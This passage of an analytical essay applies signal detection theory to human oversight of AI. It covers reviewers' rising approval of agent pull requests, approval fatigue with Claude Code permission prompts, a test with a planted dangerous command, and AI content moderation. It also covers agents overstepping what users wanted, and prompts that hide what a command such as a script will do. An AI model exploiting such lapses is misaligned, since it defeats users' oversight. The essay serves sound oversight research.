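The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the halves, a smaller change than between the first and last tenths. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

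To test whether these reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In all, 728 people had reviewed both kinds of code. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent code. The comparison uses monthly totals because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to compare individuals with themselves. The result is good evidence against general leniency, but better agent code would produce the same pattern, and the agents received updates during 2025.

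Yu and colleagues fitted a model to each reviewer's decisions to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with the date. However, experience and the date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so each model had little data for separating their effects.

The median size of agent pull requests stayed flat, which rules out the explanation that later changes were easier to review because they were shorter. The code may still have improved, since changes of the same size can contain different numbers of bugs.

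Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a change in the reviewers rather than in any one agent. But the same pattern would appear if all three agents had improved at the same time, and the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

### The arithmetic of a 14.5-point rise

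A reviewer's rejection rate is the share of changes that are flawed times the catch rate (H), plus the share that are sound times the false-alarm rate (F). If F is fixed and half of the changes are flawed, H must fall by 29 points for approvals to rise by 14.5 points. If a fifth are flawed, H must fall by 72.5 points. If fewer than 18% are flawed, approvals could not rise that much for a reviewer who starts at an H of 0.80, even if H fell to zero.

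Alternatively, the code may have improved while the reviewer stayed the same. With H at 0.80 and F at 0.10, each one-point drop in the flaw rate raises the approval rate by 0.7 points, so a 14.5-point rise would require the flaw rate to fall by about 21 points, a big improvement in seven months.

Both calculations treat every review as an approval or a rejection, but more than half of these reviews were comments without a verdict. If those comments counted as rejections, 89% of the changes would have to be flawed for a reviewer with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10 to reach the initial approval rate of 27.9%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything, which suggests that many of them comment and leave the verdict to somebody else.

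Because a pull request can receive several reviews, a reviewer's approval rate can also rise even if their decisions don't change. A reviewer who used to comment twice before approving, and now comments once, raises their rate from 33% to 50%. Fewer comment-only reviews accounted for 8.9 points of the 14.5-point rise in approval rate, and fewer requests for changes accounted for the other 5.6.

A rough correction is to count only the reviews with a verdict. Approvals then rise from 71% to 88%. A reviewer with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10 approves 71% of changes if 27% of them are flawed. That reviewer's approval rate could rise to 88% for three quite different reasons.

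| | Flaw rate | H | F | Approvals | Flawed share of approved changes | Flawed share of rejected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 27% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 71% | 7% | 74% |
| Better code | 2% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 88% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Higher threshold, same d' | 27% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 88% | 18% | 94% |
| 59% approved unread | 27% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 88% | 20% | 74% |

The approval rate is the same in the last three rows, although the project merges almost no flawed code in one of them and a lot in the other two. The cause may be a mixture, because a lower flaw rate also raises the ideal threshold.

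The table omits lost sensitivity because, with the same c, it reduces approvals when 27% of changes are flawed. Even if half of the changes were flawed, a reviewer whose d' fell to zero would approve only 59% of all changes, up from 55%. Without any record of defects, Yu and colleagues' results show only that reviewers became readier to approve agent code, by raising their threshold or reading less, or that the code improved, or both. Reviewers may also have lost some sensitivity, but this cannot be determined from approval rates alone.

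### Habituation or rational trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which reviewers automatically inspect less after many good experiences. The main alternative is rational trust, in which reviewers learn that an agent's code is usually sound and so require more evidence before they object. In signal detection terms, rational trust raises the threshold for objecting, while habituation is closer to lapses or to stopping the search early.

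Yu and colleagues base their argument for habituation on inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code. These fell by 22%, and fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers reason that reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before.

The shift towards approvals could account for much of the fall in comments, because reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. If approvals never carried inline comments and every other kind of review averaged 1.4 throughout, the rise in approvals would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues observed. Approvals surely carry some comments, so the true contribution is smaller, but at 0.3 comments per approval the rise would still reduce the average by 14%. The correlation has the same weakness.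 Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

A reviewer with good reason to trust the code also has good reason to read less of it, because reading takes time and an hour of reading finds fewer bugs when there are fewer to find. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduction may be rational but think it is too large to be entirely so. However, they have no measure of code quality from which to estimate how large a rational reduction would be.

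*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviews, slightly weakens the case for habituation. It measured the quality of 10,104 inline comments in four ways: variety of vocabulary, information per word, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for or proposed something. None of these measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, and the average comment stayed between 16 and 20 words long. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per review, but those comments were about as detailed as before.

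These measures capture how a comment is written, not whether it identifies a real bug. A reviewer could keep writing specific remarks about variable names while missing a security hole. A comparison based on the meaning of the comments found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance, but people changed in different directions. Some of that change may reflect differences in the code they reviewed.

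If an agent starts to make more mistakes, a reviewer with rational trust should notice and become stricter again, while a habituated one should carry on approving. People's own accounts suggest that both rational trust and habituation occur. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI before running their laboratory study of programmers. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or the AI had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including one who was jolted by a citation to a nonexistent article.

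### Backlog

Longer waits for a review could mean either that reviewers read more carefully or that pull requests sat in a queue. The GitHub records can't separate the two, because they show when a review arrived but not when the reviewer opened the code. Yu and colleagues suspect that queues grew longer and reading times shorter. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that time to merge for agent pull requests in general was largely stable from quarter to quarter, so longer queues may have been a problem mainly for people who review a lot of agent code.

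*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on workload. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

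The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

This looks like what overloaded people would do, but the expected drop in code quality did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. Both figures should have risen if reviewers had begun to let more bugs through, unless the AI reviewers caught the bugs instead or the code had improved. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution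 that their measures miss many defects and outages.

A heavy load could also lead projects to merge code that nobody has reviewed. Yu and colleagues' data cannot show this, because they contain only reviews that took place. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in open-source projects the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human code.

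*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, humans reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit them in bulk. They reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that figure barely changed between 2024 and 2026.

### Hidden bugs in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can plant bugs, so they know which code is flawed. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was ready. In each round, one program was correct, one failed the automatic checks, and one had a "silent" defect, a bug that the checks did not detect. One such program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The instructions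 warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. They then saw how their three programs had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. The improvement remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for differences between the tasks. Those differences were large, with 8% of participants fixing the hardest bug and 75% fixing the easiest.

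In both rounds, about 92% of participants did something beyond running the automatic checks, but how far their checking got changed in the second round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the bug | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| Recognised the bug | 11 of 36 | 19 of 35 |

Among participants whose own tests exposed the bug, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increase could reflect a lower threshold, because someone who has just learned that their code was faulty will take an odd result more seriously. One participant said the feedback made them suspect a trap. The increase could also reflect higher sensitivity, because practice may have taught people which tests to run and how to read the results.

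False rejections would help to decide between the two. Participants received 72 correct programs, and those who had become more suspicious should have "repaired" more of these in the second round. But Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected correct code, so neither sensitivity (d') nor threshold (c) can be calculated.

The order of the tasks also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Bursts of frequent targets similarly made baggage screeners more alert, but here the effect apparently disappeared after one correct program.

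The result is fragile, though, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so 50% is not much of an improvement, and 9% is the unusual figure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Participants' confidence did not predict their success. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect in place, and their average rating barely changed after the feedback. Time spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

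Another experiment did record both kinds of error. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition a program's result must meet. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and accepted 74% of the right ones, so H was 0.49 and F was 0.26. These rates give a d' of only 0.62 and a c of 0.33.

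These programmers could barely tell wrong assertions from right ones, and they leaned towards approval even though half of the items were flawed. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Kaufman and colleagues tested each person once, on ten items, so their results describe initial performance rather than a decline. But they show that a reviewer can miss half of the errors without having become tired or complacent. Sensitivity (d') was also so low that it had little room to fall.

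### Skill loss among programmers

Programmers who let an AI write their code may get less practice at finding errors, which could lower their sensitivity as reviewers. The best evidence is a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 experienced Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

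The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write everything scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have scored well anyway.

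The experiment measured how much people learned in about half an hour. It did not test whether experts lose skills they already have, or how well anyone reviews code. It applies most directly to programmers reviewing code that uses a library they have only worked with through an AI. They may never have learned enough about the library to see what is wrong with the code.

Skill loss can explain at most part of Yu and colleagues' results, because lower sensitivity alone would not have halved the requests for changes. It could contribute indirectly if reviewers who feel unable to judge the code defer to the agent.

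### Records that could show which changes were flawed

To find out whether reviewers miss more than they used to, researchers need to know which changes were flawed. Some look for reverts, changes that undo earlier ones. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched for reverts in the file that each pull request had altered most, over the 90 days after the merge. Such reverts followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's.

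*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that developers also revert sound code, for instance when they redesign a feature. Developers often fix a bug without reverting anything, and Kraishan's method would miss those fixes.

Later bug fixes are a closer match. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for fixes to the same files within 30 days of a merge and found a possible fix for 22.9% of agent pull requests. People and an AI model then checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change, which left 4.5% of agent pull requests with a verified fix. Counting every possible fix would therefore have overstated the problem fivefold. In the same projects, the odds that a merged change needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans.

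Revert rates and fix rates can conflict. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes, 5.5%, in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study. Both studies drew on the same large collection of agent pull requests, which Yu and colleagues also used, but selected different projects from it. A team that tracked only one of these measures might conclude that its reviewers were improving when the other measure suggested they were getting worse.

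Security reports can confirm that a flaw was serious. But few changes lead to a report, and those reports may arrive years later, so most teams would have too few to detect drift. Automated scans give faster but lower-quality results. Kraishan searched for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Such patterns are not necessarily vulnerabilities, and an early version of one of his search rules inflated the results for its category about 150-fold.

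All of these records concern merged code, so they can reveal misses but not false rejections, because a rejected change has no chance to fail. Nor does a rejection prove that the change was flawed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had been closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation. Estimating F would require re-examining a sample of rejected changes.

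A team can avoid the wait and measure the catch rate directly by seeding bugs in otherwise sound changes. It can measure the false rejection rate with changes it has already verified as sound. The difficulty of the seeded bugs has to stay the same from month to month, as with the threats projected onto baggage X-rays. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, switching from the easiest bug to the hardest would have lowered the success rate from 75% to 8% with no change in the reviewers.

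It may already be possible to partly answer the question for the reviewers on GitHub. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues call defect rates after merging the cleanest test of whether agents' code improved, but they had no such data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have since shown how to build them from the same collection. The 400 reviewers gave roughly 1,700 approvals in the early half of their reviews and 2,100 in the late half. If 4% of the early approvals needed a fix, a rise to 6% among the late ones would probably be distinguishable from chance. A fall would support the explanation that the code improved, while a rise would suggest that reviewers were letting more bugs through. A rise would not show whether they had raised their threshold or stopped reading.

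## Approving the actions of AI agents

While writing code, an AI agent may do things that don't show in the finished code, such as deleting a folder, reading a file of passwords or sending data to an outside service. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before taking such a step. The user has to decide in the middle of other work, and some mistakes can't be undone.

### Permission prompts and approval rates

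In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can allow the action once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse it. Most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That line may not show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

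Users approved 93% of these requests in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many people approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

As with code review, a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The rate may have risen from 93% only because Claude Code proposed fewer bad actions or because the mix of users changed.

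Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of those plans. A reviewer who rejects 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones would reject 39% of plans if about 41% were flawed. But the same reviewer would reject at least 10% of prompts even if no commands were dangerous, which is well above the 3% that users reject. So users must handle plans and prompts differently. They may want more evidence before refusing a command, leave many prompts unread, or find a harmless command easier to recognise than a sound plan. They may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

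### One dangerous command per session

In August, Anthropic also reported an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

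Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) both depend on how often testers refused harmless prompts, which Anthropic does not report for either early or late in a session. Suppose, for illustration, that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, which is the share of all prompts that users refuse in everyday work. At least three things could then have happened later in the session.

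| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, same refusals of harmless prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, higher threshold only | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, more prompts approved unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If late testers still refused 3% of harmless prompts, they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 0.5% of harmless prompts, they could tell the two apart as well as the early testers but wanted more evidence before refusing. If the only change was that they lapsed more often, they would have approved about 71% of prompts unread, on top of any that people already skipped early in a session, and judged the rest as before.

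On these figures, a loss of sensitivity alone cannot explain the whole decline. If c stayed at 1.42, a tester who could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones would still refuse 8% of both, so a catch rate of 5% requires a higher c or more lapses. But this conclusion depends on the borrowed 3%. If early testers refused only 1% of harmless prompts, a complete loss of sensitivity would be just about enough to explain the decline.

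The borrowed rate may well be too high. People working on their own projects sometimes refuse a harmless command because they would rather do the job another way, and a paid tester has less reason to care how the job is done.

An experiment like this could easily supply the missing rate. Suppose 300 testers each answered 20 harmless prompts after their fiftieth prompt. A steady F of 3% would produce about 180 refusals, while lapses would produce about 53 and a higher threshold about 30. Lapses and a higher threshold would still be hard to tell apart, because a small error in the 5% catch rate changes both predictions. Response times would help distinguish them.

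Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers behind each percentage. If 100 people saw the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 5% runs from about 2% to 11%, clearly below 17%. If only 20 did, 5% is a single refusal, and the difference from 17% could be chance.

#### Whether early and late testers were comparable

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth prompt.

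Suppose that half of the testers are careful, refuse 23% of dangerous commands and see 30 prompts in a session. The other half click fast, refuse 5% and see 100 prompts. Each session has one dangerous command, which appears at a random point. Only fast clickers get past the fiftieth prompt, so the refusal rate after that point is 5%. Careful testers see two-thirds of the dangerous commands that appear earlier, so the refusal rate for those is 17%. The overall rate is 14%.

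These results nearly match Anthropic's, although nobody in the example changed during the session. Real testers probably did change somewhat, since detections consistently fall in watch-keeping experiments. Anthropic could find out how much by comparing responses to early and late commands only among testers whose sessions ran well past 50 prompts, provided that the command appeared at a random point.

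#### The setting and the sponsor

The artificial setting may have lowered the catch rate throughout. Testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have damaged anything of theirs, while refusing it could delay their work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised the rate.

The ideal threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the formula makes the early testers' assumed rates of 17% and 3% ideal when the stakes on a dangerous command are about 270 times those on a harmless one. Losing a company's production database would be far more than 270 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, but losing a folder in a test environment might not be. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people approve dangerous commands when little is at stake than it is of how often they would do so at work.

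Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that automated checks would replace manual approval as the default for many Claude Code users, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want more detail. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. For the human testers, it reported only the misses, not how often they blocked harmless actions.

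### From approving actions to watching the agent

Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

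Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users may be as able to recognise a bad action, and as ready to object to one, as they were before, but now supervise at different times and in different ways. Counting only their answers to approval prompts would then exaggerate the loss of oversight.

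The switch to automatic approval could account for the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupt far more often when approving automatically. If turns are spread evenly across sessions, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when approving automatically. A smaller gap would mean that experience also made people interrupt more within the same mode. Anthropic doesn't report the rate for each mode.

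Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people learning how to turn the prompts off. The heaviest users may have been unusual from the start. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

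Users who interrupt an agent more often aren't necessarily catching more errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Because an interruption can be a useful instruction even when the agent has done nothing wrong, the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors or how often they wrongly reject actions.

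*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, suggests that people interrupt an agent mostly to correct its approach. As a reason for stepping in, 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent is a poor way to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second, though it may be a good way to catch a bad approach that unfolds over several minutes.

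How much this matters depends on how often agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Checking afterwards may be enough for most of the others, so the switch is reasonable for many tasks. But a user who turns off the prompts to avoid approving harmless actions also turns them off for the irreversible ones.

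The survey gives some reason to doubt that users compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often when an approval prompt did appear. They were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. However, the survey relied on self-reports and did not follow anyone over time.

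Automatic approval also makes approval rates harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, prompts can catch at most about 75% of them, however carefully people read. The remaining prompts come from a changing group of users and commands. If the least patient users turn prompts off, those still answering them will look more careful on average, even if each of them has become less careful.

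### Why people stop reading

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who use agents also give reasons other than tiredness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

One interviewee was careful at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. The interviewee who called the process exhausting still read each request before deciding.

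These accounts could describe a higher threshold, lapses or both. None describes losing the ability to recognise a dangerous command, but such a loss would be hard to notice without feedback.

In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues suspect that these answers understate the decline in care. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found that only 3 of 16 agent users read prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

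Permanent approval can cover much more than the request that prompted it. Li and colleagues describe a user who permits an agent to search files in a sales folder. If the permission applies to the search tool as a whole, one hurried click can let the agent search the user's entire home directory later without asking.

Still, many people are selective about what they skip. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The ideal-threshold rule recommends roughly this, because a miss does less damage in such an environment. Being selective works only if people can recognise risky requests at a glance, which they can't do when the danger is inside a script.

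Careful habits in one kind of review also don't seem to carry over to another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to skip more prompts.

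These results suggest that people skip prompts more because of the number of prompts and the time they take than because they are careless in general or unaware of the risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reaches a similar conclusion from 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

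If tiredness is the main cause, a break should bring refusals back up, as it did among mammogram readers. If people have learned that nearly every request is harmless, a break should make less difference. The surveys and interviews can't distinguish these explanations, and Anthropic's experiment did not test breaks.

### What the prompt shows

People may also approve dangerous actions because the approval prompt leaves out information they need to judge them. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices, and a reviewer who sees only this request cannot know that.

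In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 80 volunteers to four groups of 20, and each person decided whether to approve six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in total. The first group saw a plain prompt with a short description. The second also saw the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw those details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but the display linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the file came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor.

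Because Hossain and colleagues report refusals of both kinds of request, d' and c can be calculated for each display.

| Display | H | F | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

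People caught more unsafe requests with the consequence-based display than with the plain prompt, but they also refused more legitimate ones. Estimated sensitivity rose by 0.52 and the threshold fell by 0.57. The fall in the threshold is more certain. If all decisions were independent, its 95% interval would be 0.30 to 0.84, compared with −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in sensitivity. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true intervals are probably wider.

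It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from stating the consequence. The group with the full log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the group with the consequence-based display approved 24.2%. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Most of the overall improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

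Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than users meet in practice. If people raised their threshold until they refused only 3% of legitimate requests, and d' stayed the same, they would catch about 27% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 46% with the consequence-based display. So better information could still help when unsafe requests are rare, but people would miss more than half of them.

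These results compare different displays, not the same people's decisions over time. Like the study of AI-written assertions, they show that a low catch rate need not result from a decline. A team with a low catch rate should check what its approval prompts contain before concluding that its reviewers are worn out.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that the result also depends strongly on the action being reviewed. In its experiment, people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and refused 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d' of 1.81 and a c of 0.66. They refused only 12% of requests to call the airport to confirm a flight, but 79%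 of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Many may have been happy for the agent to make the call, so approving it may not have been a mistake.

If Anthropic's early testers had been as sensitive as Yan's participants, their catch rate of 17% would mean they refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts. The tasks differed too much for this to be an estimate, but it shows how uncertain the borrowed rate of 3% is.

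Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another 35 participants first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first, or never do it. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who reviewed each action individually.

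Part of that gap could arise because people whose rules blocked an action never saw a prompt for it. But even counting the actions blocked by rules, participants with rules stopped 40% of excessive actions, while those without rules stopped 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they left most decisions until a prompt appeared. Yan's study does not show why they then approved more. The session took about 11 minutes, so the study also cannot show whether fewer prompts would keep people attentive over weeks.

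The same uncertainty applies to better displays. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the typical decision took 17 seconds longer with the consequence-based display than with the plain prompt. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, that adds about 28 minutes, and people gave the time prompts take as one reason they no longer read them.

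## Content moderation

AI systems now make many moderation decisions on large social media platforms without human involvement. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. Human moderators still check posts that AI flags, decide user appeals, and audit samples of automated removals.

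At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, people write the policies, evaluate the AI and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). However, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to Meta employees, review teams have been cut to two-thirds or half of their former size. Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. A threshold shift alone would not normally improve both figures, so if they are right, the AI is more sensitive than the moderators it replaces, but both figures depend on who decided what counted as a mistake.

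### Harmful posts and wrong decisions

A moderator usually asks whether a post breaks the rules. When the moderator reviews an AI's decision, the signal is instead an error by the AI, either removing a harmless post or leaving up one that breaks the rules. The moderator rejects the decision by restoring the post in the first case and taking it down in the second.

Suppose a moderator at first judges 80% of violating posts and 10% of harmless ones to be violations. Later the moderator becomes stricter, and these rates rise to 90% and 20%.

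| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the AI removed, at first | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Posts the AI removed, later | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Posts the AI left up, at first | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Posts the AI left up, later | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The moderator has become more willing to approve the AI's removals and less willing to approve its decisions to leave posts up. A team that pooled equal numbers of the two kinds of decision would get an H of 85% and an F of 15% in both periods and conclude that nothing had changed.

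### How the AI selects the cases

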